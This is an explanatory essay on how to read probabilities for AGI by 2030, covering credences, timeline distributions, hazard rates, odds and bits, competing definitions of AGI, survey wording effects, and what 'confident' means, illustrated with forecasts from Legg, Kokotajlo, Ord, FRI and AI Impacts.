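# Probabilities for AGI by 2030: what counts as high, low or strategically poor, and how to argue across large disagreements

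## What does a probability for AGI by 2030 assert?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work. Forecasts of its arrival matter for research budgets, careers and public policy. They often give a probability of AGI by a certain date, such as a 20 per cent chance by 2030. Informed people's probabilities for 2030 range from under 1 per cent to well over 50 per cent.

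In *Do confident short timelines make sense?* (2025), the AI safety researchers Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Abram Demski spent several weeks discussing one such gap. Demski started from about 60 per cent for AGI by 2030, while Benson-Tilsen put it at about 1 per cent, or perhaps half that. Both follow the field closely, and they agreed on many weaknesses of the AI systems of the day, so the size of the gap is puzzling. Explaining it starts with working out what each of them was claiming.

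### Credence

The 60 per cent is a credence, the probability that a person gives to a claim. It cannot be a frequency, because the 2020s happen only once. A credence gets its content from the choices it would make reasonable. Suppose a ticket pays £100 if AGI arrives by 2030 and nothing otherwise. Someone with a credence of 60 per cent should regard £60 as the fair price, and someone with a credence of 1 per cent should regard £1 as the fair price. If the second person sells the ticket to the first for £20, the buyer expects to gain £40 and the seller expects to gain £19.

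A sincere believer in AGI by 2030 could still turn this ticket down, because £100 might be worth very little in a world that AGI has transformed, and nothing if nobody is left to collect it. A loan avoids this problem. The sceptic hands over £400 today, and the believer pays back £1,000 at the start of 2031, but only if AGI has not arrived. Leaving interest aside, a believer who gives AGI a 60 per cent chance expects to repay £400 and so breaks even, while a sceptic who gives it 1 per cent expects to get £990 back. Few people sign such contracts, but imagining one forces them to turn a vague feeling into a number, which they should then use in their other decisions too.

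A 60 per cent credence in AGI by 2030 is also some way short of a prediction that it will arrive by then. Someone with that credence thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that it won't, and should not be astonished if it doesn't.

### One point on a curve

A probability of AGI by a single date is a small part of what a forecaster believes. The forecaster's timeline distribution assigns probabilities to every possible arrival date and to "never". Adding up the probabilities for all dates before a given date gives the cumulative probability by that date, so "60 per cent by 2030" is one point on the cumulative curve.

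Listeners tend to infer probabilities for other dates from the one they are given. Benson-Tilsen, for instance, assumed that somebody who says 10 per cent by 2030 would also say something like 20 per cent by 2035. That is a sensible guess, but the first figure does not entail the second. Somebody who says 1 per cent by 2030 need not think AGI is centuries away, either. In an earlier post, *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, Benson-Tilsen asked for work on worlds where AGI comes in 20 or 50 years, alongside work on the next ten.

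In conversation, people usually summarise the curve rather than describe all of it. The mode is the most likely year. The median is the date by which the cumulative probability reaches 50 per cent. An 80 per cent interval runs from the date at which the cumulative probability reaches 10 per cent to the date at which it reaches 90, leaving a one-in-five chance that the truth lies outside. Timeline distributions start abruptly at the present, rise to an early peak and trail off over decades. It therefore matters whether a person quotes the mode or the median, which would coincide in a symmetrical bell curve.

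Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster and co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, has a reputation as a leading advocate of early dates, and he publishes his distributions in full. One of them, current in 2026, concerns AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Its mode is 2028, but he gives only a 27 per cent chance that such AI will exist by then. His median is 2030, and his 80 per cent interval runs from 2027 to after 2050. A reader who is told only the mode or the median could wrongly picture a window a couple of years wide, when Kokotajlo gives about a one-in-ten chance to a wait of more than 25 years.

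The same skew makes disagreements look larger than they are when people compare only medians. In *AI Timelines* (2023), Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil gave medians of 4, 13 and 40 years until AI could do 99 per cent of the jobs that people then did fully remotely. The longest median was ten times the shortest, but the three probability curves had much the same shape, stretched by different amounts, and overlapped a good deal.

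Curves also go out of date. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), published in April 2026, reports that Kokotajlo had moved one of his medians from late 2029 to mid-2028 within three months. That median was for a lesser milestone, the point at which an AGI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

Public figures usually give much less detail than this. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, now expects that AGI could arrive within two to three years, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026), but he attached no probability. If "by 2028" is his median, he puts the chance of AGI by then at one half, but if it is his mode, the chance could be nearer a quarter, assuming a curve shaped like Kokotajlo's.

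In *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) compared two of Hassabis's forecasts that appear to contradict each other: "5 to 10 years", from January 2026, and "2030 plus or minus a year", from a few months later. Hassabis may have changed his mind, and he has since said that his estimates are moving nearer. But without probabilities attached, nobody can tell how far he moved, because both forecasts could describe the same skewed curve, with its peak around 2030 and most of its middle half in the 2030s.

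### Why nobody should quote the mean

In *What Do You Mean by a Two-Year AGI Timeline?*, Koby Lewis (2026) points out that a timeline can't be an expected waiting time if the forecaster gives any probability to AGI never arriving, whether because another catastrophe comes first or because governments enforce a permanent ban. An expected waiting time is the sum of each possible wait multiplied by its probability. Even a 1 per cent chance of "never" makes that sum infinite if "never" counts as an infinite wait, and undefined if "never" has no waiting time. Many people who hear "a two-year timeline" will still take it for this kind of average.

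One fix is to use the conditional mean, which averages only over the cases in which AGI arrives, but this can also mislead. Suppose somebody gives a 90 per cent chance to "never" and spreads the remaining 10 per cent evenly over the next four years. The conditional mean is two years, so this person could truthfully report a two-year timeline while thinking AGI very unlikely. Lewis guesses that most people mean the median, as forecasting sites such as Metaculus do. That is plausible, but one reader replied that he usually thinks in terms of the mode, which tends to give earlier dates.

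Someone can be sure that AGI will come eventually and still have a forecast whose mean wait is infinite. A contributor to *Forecasting thread AI timelines* (2020) used a rule of thumb to estimate the remaining wait from the age of the field, counted from the Dartmouth summer workshop of 1956. The field was then 64 years old, and the rule gave waits of about 21, 64 and 192 years at the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. Those figures fit a formula in which the chance of waiting more than t years is 64/(64 + t). That chance approaches zero as t grows, so AGI is certain to arrive eventually, but it falls so slowly that the mean wait is infinite.

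The problem is milder with less extreme curves, but still serious. If a forecaster moves the last 10 per cent of his probability from around 2060 to around 2260, his mean shifts by 20 years, but his median and his probability for 2030 don't change.

### Hazard rates and the two meanings of "by 2030"

We can also describe the same curve by its hazard rate, which is the probability that AGI arrives in a given year if it has not arrived before. If the hazard rate is h every year, the probability that AGI does not arrive within n years is (1 − h)^n, and the probability that it does is 1 − (1 − h)^n.

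A constant rate also shows that the mode, the single most likely year, can be a poor guide to when AGI will arrive. At 10 per cent a year, the chance of arrival is 10 per cent in the first year, 9 per cent in the second (a tenth of the remaining 90), 8.1 per cent in the third, and so on. The first year is the most likely, and it would still be if the rate were one in a thousand. At the 10 per cent rate, the median falls in the seventh year and the mean in the tenth.

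A 60 per cent probability of AGI between the middle of 2025 and the end of 2030, a period of five and a half years, corresponds to a constant rate of about 15 per cent a year. A probability of 1 per cent over the same period corresponds to just under 0.2 per cent a year.

"By 2030" can mean "before 1 January 2030" or "by 31 December 2030". Demski used both, writing "< 2030" in the dialogue and "end-of-year 2030" in the comments below it. Another essay, *On January 1 2030 there will be no AGI*, uses the earlier date. At a constant rate, a forecaster who gives 60 per cent by the end of 2030 gives about 53 per cent by its beginning. That seven-point difference is enough to confuse a comparison between forecasters at 50 and 60 per cent, but far too small to explain a gap between 60 and 1 per cent. The choice of date can also move a forecast across 50 per cent. Kokotajlo's median falls within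 2030, so he thinks his milestone is less likely than not by the start of the year and more likely than not by the end.

A forecast for a fixed deadline should fall as time passes without AGI. Suppose a forecaster said in mid-2025 that AGI had a 60 per cent chance of arriving by the end of 2030. If it hasn't arrived by the end of 2026, four of the original five and a half years remain, and at the same yearly rate the forecast should drop to about 49 per cent, because some of the probability lay on dates that have passed. A forecaster who still says 60 per cent at that point has become more bullish, since 60 per cent over four years requires a rate of about 20 per cent a year.

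Most forecasters do not assume that the chance of AGI is the same each year. Benson-Tilsen compared a constant chance to drawing a ball each year from an urn in which 10 per cent of the balls mean AGI, and asked why Demski's yearly chances instead dropped so sharply after 2030. Demski gave two reasons. First, investment in computing clusters has been growing exponentially, and that growth cannot continue much beyond 2030, so progress should slow. Second, if the build-up ends without anything dramatic, it would be some evidence that the current approach to AI was never going to be enough.

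The second reason applies even if nothing slows down. Suppose a forecaster is evenly split between two hypotheses. Under the first, current methods are nearly enough, and AGI has a 30 per cent chance of arriving each year. Under the second, they are not, and the chance is 1 per cent. Her probability of AGI in the first year is the average, 15.5 per cent. Each year without AGI is evidence against the first hypothesis, because such years are less likely if it is true. Her probability for the next year falls to 13 per cent after one year without AGI and to about 5 per cent after five, although the yearly chance is constant under each hypothesis.

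Kokotajlo's curve rises before it falls. The table divides it by American presidential terms; the last two columns follow from the first by arithmetic.

| Period | Probability of arrival in the period | Probability if it has not come earlier | Approximate rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 to January 2029 | 28% | 28% | 11% |
| January 2029 to January 2033 | 35% | 49% | 15% |
| January 2033 to January 2037 | 13% | 35% | 10% |
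| Later or never | 24% | | |

Two people can therefore agree on a 60 per cent probability of AGI by the end of 2030 but disagree about the years after. Suppose one of them assumes a constant 15 per cent chance each year that AGI arrives, given that it hasn't already. Her probability rises to about 83 per cent by the end of 2035. The other's rises only to 66 per cent if he thinks the yearly chance drops to 3 per cent after 2030.

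### Odds and bits

Percentage points are a poor measure of how far apart two credences are. Moving from 50 to 60 per cent and moving from 1 to 11 per cent both cover ten points, but the first is a modest change of mind and the second turns a remote possibility into a serious one. Odds, the probability for a claim divided by the probability against it, show this difference. The first move raises the odds from 1 to 1.5, a factor of 1.5, and the second raises them from about 0.01 to about 0.12, a factor of about 12.

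Odds also make it simple to update on evidence. A person multiplies her odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. An observation that is twice as probable if AGI is coming by 2030 as it is otherwise doubles the odds. That is one bit of evidence for the claim, and an observation that halves the odds is one bit against it. Bits add up as long as the observations are independent, meaning that the second doesn't just repeat the first.

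Going from 1 per cent to 60 per cent means raising the odds from about 0.01 to 1.5, roughly 150-fold, or 7.2 bits. Seven independent observations, each twice as likely on one view as on the other, would supply 7 of those bits. Measured in bits, 11 per cent is about midway between the two positions, although in percentage points it is much closer to the sceptic's. By the end of the dialogue Demski had halved his probability to about 30 per cent, but this covered only 1.8 of the 7.2 bits that had separated him from Benson-Tilsen.

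## Which event is meant, and what probability do people give it?

Benson-Tilsen and Demski had weeks to work out what they disagreed about, but most forecasts reach the public as only a number or year for "AGI". People use that word for events that could be decades apart, and some think one of those events has already happened.

In September 2026 Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind who helped to popularise the term AGI, said it was premature to declare that AGI had arrived. Executives at Nvidia and OpenAI had recently claimed that it had, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports* (2026). In February an article in *Nature* had argued that the best models of the day qualified as AGI. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes on AI timelines, would set the bar higher but grants that the matter is open to debate. He compares AGI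 to a cloud around a mountain. Hikers at the foot of the mountain know what it means to be inside the cloud, but once the mist thickens they cannot identify the step that took them in. Forecasters in 2026 already face this difficulty, so they need to specify the event in much more detail than they did ten years ago.

### Minimal AGI and the Metaculus tests

Legg's own forecast is for "minimal AGI", an artificial agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people can typically do. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* (2025) describes his proposed test. The system must first pass a broad suite of these tasks. Teams of people then get full access to every detail of the system and search for weak points. If they find none after months of trying, it counts as minimal AGI. Full AGI, as Legg defines it, would also cover exceptional achievements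 such as new scientific theories and symphonies. He expects it three to six years after minimal AGI.

In ITPro Today's *DeepMind Co-founder* (2024), Legg stood by his long-standing forecast of a 50 per cent chance of AGI by 2028, and he still held to it in September 2026. In late November he raised it to 65 per cent, the business magazine Inc. Russia reported, amid a run of AI-assisted results in mathematics and physics that other scientists had only partly checked. Even while the figure stayed at 50 per cent, the forecast was becoming bolder because less time remained. If "by 2028" means by the end of that year, 50 per cent implied a constant yearly chance of about 13 per cent in March 2024 and about 26 per cent in September 2026. The new figure implies about 40 per cent a year.

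The forecasting site Metaculus runs two questions on when AI will pass a fixed list of tests. For "weakly general" AI, a single system must pass a basic Turing test, do well on the mathematics section of an American college entrance exam, and pass a couple of other tests, one of which involves an old Atari game. This is arguably an easier target than Legg's, because nobody gets months to look for a weakness. The harder question adds a two-hour Turing test with judges who try to trip the system up, and the system must also assemble a complicated model car, which requires robotics. In late July 2026, the Metaculus forecast was August 2028 for the weak version and October 2032 for the harder one.

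### Coders, researchers and top experts

The AI Futures Project, which includes the forecasters Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, tracks a series of milestones instead of treating AGI as a single event. The earliest is the automated coder, which concerns laying off human software engineers. Kokotajlo's median for it is mid-2028.

By some measures the companies are close to the milestone, but these measures don't settle whether they have reached it. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 90 per cent of the code Anthropic merged into its codebase as of November 2026, and that OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of AI agent effort for each workday of human labour. A company whose AI writes 90 per cent of its code might still refuse to part with the people who decide what to write and check the result.

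Full automation of AI research and development is a further step, because it includes choosing research directions. Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, said in early 2026 that the probability of this was about 25 per cent within two and a half years and 50 per cent within five. These numbers are close to his own view, before adjusting much for what other people think.

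The next milestones are AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, for which Kokotajlo's median is 2030, and then superintelligence. Kokotajlo's 80 per cent interval for superintelligence runs from 2027 to 2195, and Lifland's from 2028 to 2165. Kokotajlo's intervals for expert-level AI and superintelligence both begin in 2027 but end very far apart. He evidently expects superintelligence to follow within months if progress is fast enough to produce expert-level AI in 2027, so the choice of milestone matters a great deal in slow scenarios but hardly at all in the fastest ones.

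Demis Hassabis has one of the strictest definitions. Marcus quotes him in January 2026 as requiring every human cognitive capability, including the ability to invent something like general relativity or a new genre of art, as well as physical skill. Hassabis said then that AI systems were nowhere near this. In April, according to Tom's Guide, he still counted continual learning, memory and consistent reasoning among the unsolved problems.

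### Workers, tasks and occupations

Other definitions measure AI against jobs. In 2023, Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil forecast when AI would be able to do 99 per cent of fully remote jobs. Ord thinks a drawback of this definition is that forecasters end up estimating how hard the last 1 per cent will be. People might keep some of those jobs for reasons of legal responsibility or personal relationships, which have little to do with how powerful AI has become. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, has since given 2045 as his median for the full automation of remote work, about 18 years earlier than his 2023 median, which was 40 years away. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel chose a single ability that AI lacks, learning on the job as easily and quickly as a human in any white-collar work, and gave a median of 2032.

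The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which runs a regular survey called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, wrote a more demanding definition. AGI must be commercially available and outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of equivalent human labour. FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the answers from April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that such AI exists. Assuming this happens, the median date was 2050, with a 25 per cent chance of a date before 2039 and a 75 per cent chance of one before 2065. Superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments, also gave 80 per cent, with a median of 2047.

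These dates assume that the panel will agree on AGI this century, which the experts consider 80 per cent likely. Multiplying by that 80 per cent gives a probability of roughly 20 per cent by 2039, 40 per cent by 2050 and 60 per cent by 2065, so AGI becomes more likely than not in the later 2050s. This is only approximate, because the median expert on one question may not be the median expert on the other.

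The organisation AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers since 2016 using two even broader criteria. It asks when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and when every occupation could be automated.

### Changing the world

Ord prefers to forecast transformative AI, and he gives three examples of what would qualify: AI that could take over from humanity if its goals were wrong, AI that has made half of all people permanently unemployable, or AI that has doubled the global rate of technological progress. He picks this threshold because most plans ought to produce results before it. One reader objected that the examples are as vague as the term AGI and differ from one another, and that people would argue for years about whether AI could take over. Ord agreed that they are vague. But with a precise milestone, he would also have to forecast how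 that milestone relates to the deadline he cares about.

His median for transformative AI is 2038, and his 80 per cent interval runs from three to a hundred years away. He puts the chance within five years at about one in five.

Benson-Tilsen also defines the event by its consequences, as the arrival of an AI whose effects on the world would be on the scale of humanity's. No exam result could establish that an AI meets this definition.

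This may not be the hardest version. FRI's expert panel also placed AI on a scale of technological importance devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, and on average gave a 35 per cent chance that by 2040 AI would matter at least as much as agriculture did. The same panel's figure for AGI by 2039 is only about 20 per cent. The comparison is loose, because the first figure is an average and the second comes from medians, but many panellists seem to think that AI could transform civilisation without beating top professionals in every office job.

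### Current credences

The table gives each person's or group's latest available statement.

| Speaker | Event | Credence or date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shane Legg | Minimal AGI | 65% by 2028 | Inc. Russia, November 2026 |
| Demis Hassabis | AGI with all human cognitive capabilities | Two to three years away; no probability | Tom's Guide, October 2026 |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | AI akin to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" | Possibly by 2026 or 2027, "almost certainly" by 2030 | Own statement, February 2025 |
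| Daniel Kokotajlo | AI as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 27% by 2028; median 2030 | Own distribution, 2026 |
| Eli Lifland | Superintelligence | 10% by 2028; 90% by 2165 | AI Futures Project, 2026 |
| Ryan Greenblatt | Full automation of AI research and development | 25% within 2.5 years; 50% within 5 | Own comment, early 2026 |
| Toby Ord | Transformative AI | About 20% within 5 years; median 2038 | Own essay, 2026 |
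| Ege Erdil | Full automation of remote work | Median 2045 | Own forecast, 2025 |
| Abram Demski | AGI | About 30% by 2030 | Dialogue, 2025 |
| Tsvi Benson-Tilsen | AGI with effects on the scale of humanity's | About 1% by 2030, or half that | Dialogue, 2025 |
| Yarrow Bouchard, forum writer | AGI that learns, adapts and creates as well as people do, and as reliably | Well under 0.1% by the end of 2032 | Own comment, 2025 |
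| FRI experts | AI that outperforms strong professionals in every non-physical occupation | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2050 | Forecasting Research Institute, May 2026 |
| FRI superforecasters | The same | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2047 | Forecasting Research Institute, May 2026 |
| Metaculus | Weakly general AI; general AI with robotics | August 2028; October 2032 | Metaculus, July 2026 |
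| AI researchers | Machines better and cheaper at every task; every occupation automatable | 50% by 2042; 50% by 2098 | AI Impacts survey, December 2024 |

Few of these people gave a probability for 2030, but some of their figures for other dates set limits on it, because a cumulative probability can't fall as the date moves later. Legg must put minimal AGI by the end of 2030 at 65 per cent or more. Greenblatt's figure for automated AI research must lie between 25 and 50 per cent. Ord's for transformative AI can't be much above 20 per cent, and Bouchard's is below 0.1 per cent. The FRI experts' figure must be under 20 per cent, and probably well under, since they give roughly 20 per cent for 2039.

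Amodei's entry is the oldest of those from individuals, and "almost certainly" is a phrase that different readers will turn into different numbers.

### How much the wording does

AI Impacts published its latest survey in September 2026, using answers it collected in December 2024. According to the Hungarian news site Portfolio (2026), respondents gave a 50 per cent chance that AI would be able to do every task by 2042 and every occupation by 2098. The date for every task had been 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023.

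The 56-year gap between 2042 and 2098 is very hard to justify. An occupation consists of tasks, so once machines do every task better and more cheaply than people, every occupation should immediately be open to automation. The survey report says that the reason for such a large gap is unknown, though differences in definition and phrasing may contribute.

In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, the RAND researchers Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) explain the gap by saying that the question about occupations requires economic deployment as well as capability. Some respondents may have read it that way, but they were asked when every occupation could be automated, and an occupation can be automatable long before any employer automates it. Perhaps people picture a benchmark when they hear "task" and a surgeon or a head teacher when they hear "occupation". The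 choice of which date to quote matters, because the task date falls within most readers' working lives and few of them will live to see the occupation date. The gap was even wider in the 2023 survey, with 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations.

Sarma and colleagues note that framing can move the estimates by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same. In the most extreme case, FRI asked in 2023 about the chance of human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 5 per cent when respondents had to give a percentage, but 1 in 15 million when they had to give a one-in-something chance and saw the odds of events such as a lightning strike as examples. Nobody seems to have run the same test on AGI, but an effect of that size on a question about AGI by 2030 could account for most of the disagreement in the table.

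### The dispute over FRI's scenarios

One of FRI's own results shows how easily a survey answer can be misread as a probability that nobody gave. In the first wave of its expert panel, in 2025, FRI described three possible states of AI at the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots load dishwashers in some homes, slowly and with occasional help. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, outcompetes any human software engineer and develops cures for cancer on its own. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) at first reported that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23 per cent chance.

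FRI had instead asked what percentage of panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as "best matching" the general level of progress. Yarrow Bouchard, who writes on the Effective Altruism Forum, described the problems in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025).

The words "best matching" cause the simpler problem. If AI stalled completely, the slow scenario would still be the closest of the three, so the 28 per cent that the experts gave it covers that scenario and any slower progress. A member of the FRI team accepted this point at once.

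The trouble with asking for a percentage of panellists is subtler, and a forum writer known as titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* (2025), worked it through. Let p be a respondent's probability that progress will be rapid. Let a be the share of panellists she expects to choose "rapid" if it is, and b the share she expects to choose it if it isn't. The average share she expects is then

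pa + (1 − p)b.

FRI scores the answers by squared error, so this average is the best answer to give. It equals p if the panel is sure to judge unanimously and correctly, so that a is 1 and b is 0. Otherwise it equals p only if the two kinds of misjudgement cancel out. Suppose she thinks that 90 per cent of the panel would recognise rapid progress, and that 20 per cent would see it even if there were none. If her probability of rapid progress is 23 per cent, she should answer 36 per cent. An answer of 23 per cent would imply a probability of only about 4 per cent.

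Few respondents probably did this algebra. The full question was three and a half pages long, mostly descriptions of the scenarios, and at least one superforecaster on the panel later admitted to misreading it. Some respondents presumably gave their own probability of rapid progress, as if FRI had asked for that. Others gave a share of votes, and nobody can now tell the two kinds of answer apart.

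FRI worded its question indirectly because people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, and a panel vote would provide an agreed outcome for scoring forecasts. Asking what the panel will say also stops stubborn respondents from just reporting their own fixed opinions. titotal would keep a question of that kind but add a direct one, which seems the obvious remedy. In December 2025 FRI changed its text to say that the average expert expects 23 per cent of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. Ezra Karger of FRI added that the report's main findings rest on several other pieces of evidence, and titotal called that fair. But the 23 per cent is a predicted vote share, so it should not be listed as anyone's credence for AGI by 2030.

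Bouchard also complained that the slow scenario was far too fast to be the lowest option, since it described something close to AGI, and that it could have pulled people's answers upwards. The FRI author replied that some respondents had the opposite complaint, that the slow scenario had already come true.

### Who gives the answers

AI Impacts invited people who had published in 2023 at six leading AI venues. It wrote to 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 responses, and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. AI Impacts thinks researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies publish less and less at such venues. This is likely to make the forecast dates later. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and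 September 2025. The academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the researchers at the companies.

FRI's panel initially included many people who study AI's effects rather than build it, among them 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. Its 60 superforecasters earned that title mostly by forecasting geopolitical questions. Metaculus draws on volunteers, and Bouchard points out that many of them belong to online communities where belief in near-term AGI is common.

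The heads of AI companies have seen systems that outsiders have not, but they also need to attract investors and staff. Hassabis has acknowledged that he used some urgent language to get governments, economists and the public to take the technology more seriously. Most of the independent forecasters in the table have made AI a large part of their working lives. Computer scientists who dismiss the idea of AGI are unlikely to publish probabilities for it.

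80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviews five groups of forecasters and finds different weaknesses in each. Every group had shortened its estimates in recent years. AGI before 2030 was within the range of expert opinion, but none of the forecasts seemed reliable enough to rule it in or out.

### Disagreements about words and disagreements about the world

Some of the forecasts in the table differ only because they are about different events. One person could hold both Legg's 65 per cent by 2028 and Ord's 20 per cent within five years, because an agent that handles ordinary cognitive tasks need not double the pace of technological progress. Legg said in 2024 that AGI might exist soon but that its practical deployment was "decades away", because costs would have to fall and robotics would have to mature. For this reason, Sarma and colleagues recommend distinguishing three stages: AI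 having a capability, organisations using it widely, and AI having transformed society.

In other cases, people use the same or similar definitions and still give very different forecasts. Marcus says he shares Hassabis's strict definition of AGI, but he is sure AGI will not arrive this decade, while Hassabis now expects it by about 2029. In 2023, Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil also gave very different answers to the same question about remote jobs. Amodei has described his target as AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things, which is close to FRI's standard of a professional at the 90th percentile. He thought such AI was almost certain by 2030, while FRI's experts expected AI to meet their standard decades later.

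The forecasts from an earlier FRI tournament are easier to compare because everyone forecast the same event, which was the philosopher Nick Bostrom affirming that AGI exists. Forecasters made their last updates in October 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT, so the probabilities are out of date, but the differences between the groups are still informative.

| Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
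|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 1% | 20.5% | 74.8% |
| All experts | 3% | 45.5% | 85% |
| AI specialists (only five people) | 9% | 46% | 87% |

The specialists' odds of AGI by 2030 were almost ten times the superforecasters', a gap of more than three bits. For 2100, the gap was a little over one bit. The groups largely agreed that AGI would come and disagreed mainly about how soon.

The two kinds of disagreement are sometimes hard to separate. Some of FRI's panellists think the slow scenario has already happened, while Bouchard thinks it describes near-AGI. They may be reading "can do half of these jobs" differently, or they may disagree about what current systems can do. Asking them to name a task from the scenario that AI still fails at would help show which.

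But people who share a definition can still disagree a great deal. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions. Murphy and colleagues split the variation in their experts' answers into the uncertainty within each person's forecast and the differences between people, and found that each accounted for roughly half. Benson-Tilsen and Demski started 7.2 bits apart and were still more than five bits apart after several weeks in which either could have asked what the other meant.

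The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a pilot study that may help explain such gaps. Forecasters gave the probability that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it had made in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median was 20 per cent among specialists in AI forecasting and 8 per cent among superforecasters. On the assumption that AI would outperform human researchers on month-long projects, the forecasters' estimates rose to 18 per cent. That figure must be the superforecasters', since the specialists' median was already higher, and it would close most of the gap between the two groups. Their disagreement seems to be mostly about whether AI will soon outperform researchers on such projects, rather than about what would follow if it did.

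## What counts as high confidence, and what as short timelines?

People who agree on the event and the date can still misunderstand each other when one calls a forecast "confident". This happened in the comments below Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Demski's dialogue. Cole Wyeth considered early AGI much more plausible than Benson-Tilsen did, but wrote that he was arguing against high confidence in short timelines. Demski asked what number he meant, and said he remembered Benson-Tilsen using the phrase for anything above 1 per cent by the end of 2030. Benson-Tilsen was surprised, since his own probability is about 1 per cent, and Demski conceded that he had probably misremembered. Benson-Tilsen did offer cutoffs of roughly 10 and 25 per cent, but for when a disagreement starts to matter.

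Wyeth answered that high confidence means at least 75 per cent and short timelines mean less than ten years, although "very short" had come to mean around 2030. He couldn't see how anyone could reasonably call 1 per cent high. Demski replied that "overconfident" only makes sense relative to a baseline. To somebody who firmly believes that 0.001 per cent is right, 1 per cent is high, because it makes the odds about a thousand times too large. He also pointed out that his own numbers during the debate had been 60, 50 and 30 per cent. None was high by Wyeth's definition, so Demski asked whether Wyeth was arguing against him at all.

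Wyeth said he was, because he thought 60 per cent by 2030 was too high. But he now preferred not to use "high confidence" for probabilities below 75 per cent, and especially not below 50, and suggested "high credence" instead. He argued that if only three lottery tickets could still win and you held one of them, you would no longer be confident of losing, but you wouldn't call yourself highly confident of winning.

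The table applies these proposals to five credences in AGI by 2030. The multiples show how far the odds exceed the baseline.

| Credence | High by a 75% cutoff? | High for someone who thinks 1% is right? | High for someone who thinks 30% is right? | Wyeth's revised wording, from someone who thinks 1% is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No | No | No | Neither phrase |
| 10% | No | Yes, 11 times | No | High credence |
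| 30% | No | Yes, 42 times | No | High credence |
| 60% | No | Yes, about 150 times | Yes, 3.5 times | Preferably high credence |
| 90% | Yes | Yes, about 890 times | Yes, 21 times | High confidence |

A listener can apply the fixed cutoff without knowing what the speaker believes, but it provides no word for the range from 10 to 60 per cent, where much of the argument about 2030 takes place. Under Demski's rule, a listener who hears "high" learns only that the speaker would have given a lower number. Wyeth's revised wording keeps the two ideas apart, but it relies on a difference between "credence" and "confidence" that few people would notice. It is also strange to call 10 per cent "high credence"; "too high" would be clearer.

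The cutoff also needs a date. Demski's initial 60 per cent by the end of 2030 is below 75 per cent, but his probability over the ten years in Wyeth's definition of "short" might reach it. We would have to ask him about the years after 2030 to know whether he had high confidence in short timelines.

### Four meanings of "confident"

Benson-Tilsen opened the dialogue by saying he didn't understand how people such as Demski had become confident that AGI was coming soon. He recalled Demski's probability as around 50 per cent by 2029. People wouldn't normally call that confidence, so by "confident" he must have meant something other than assigning a high probability. People use the word in at least four senses.

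High confidence can mean a probability near 1. In this sense Benson-Tilsen is the most confident person in the dialogue, because a 1 per cent chance of AGI by 2030 is a 99 per cent chance of no AGI by then. Listeners easily miss this because doubting a dramatic prediction sounds cautious, as it sometimes is. But someone who says 30 per cent is much less sure of what will happen than someone who says 1 per cent.

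People also call a forecast confident, or more usually "overconfident", when they think the probability is higher than the evidence supports. This can apply to any number. A forecast of 30 per cent is overconfident if the evidence supports only 1 per cent, even though it is still a prediction that AGI probably won't come. If the evidence supports 20 per cent, a forecast of 1 per cent is overconfident in the other direction. Most of Benson-Tilsen's complaint seems to be of this kind, and the number alone can't settle it because it depends on what the evidence supports.

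A third sense of high confidence is having a narrow timeline distribution. Toby Ord argues against narrow distributions in *Broad Timelines*, the Forethought essay that contains his forecast for transformative AI. He thinks well-informed people disagree too much for anyone to be sure of a small range of years, and most forecasters who publish their distributions don't claim to be. Epoch AI collected leading forecasts in 2023, and every one had an 80 per cent interval at least 50 years wide. But a forecaster who gives only a median can easily sound confident in this sense, because Ord writes that most people treat the named year as the moment they may start complaining that the event hasn't happened.

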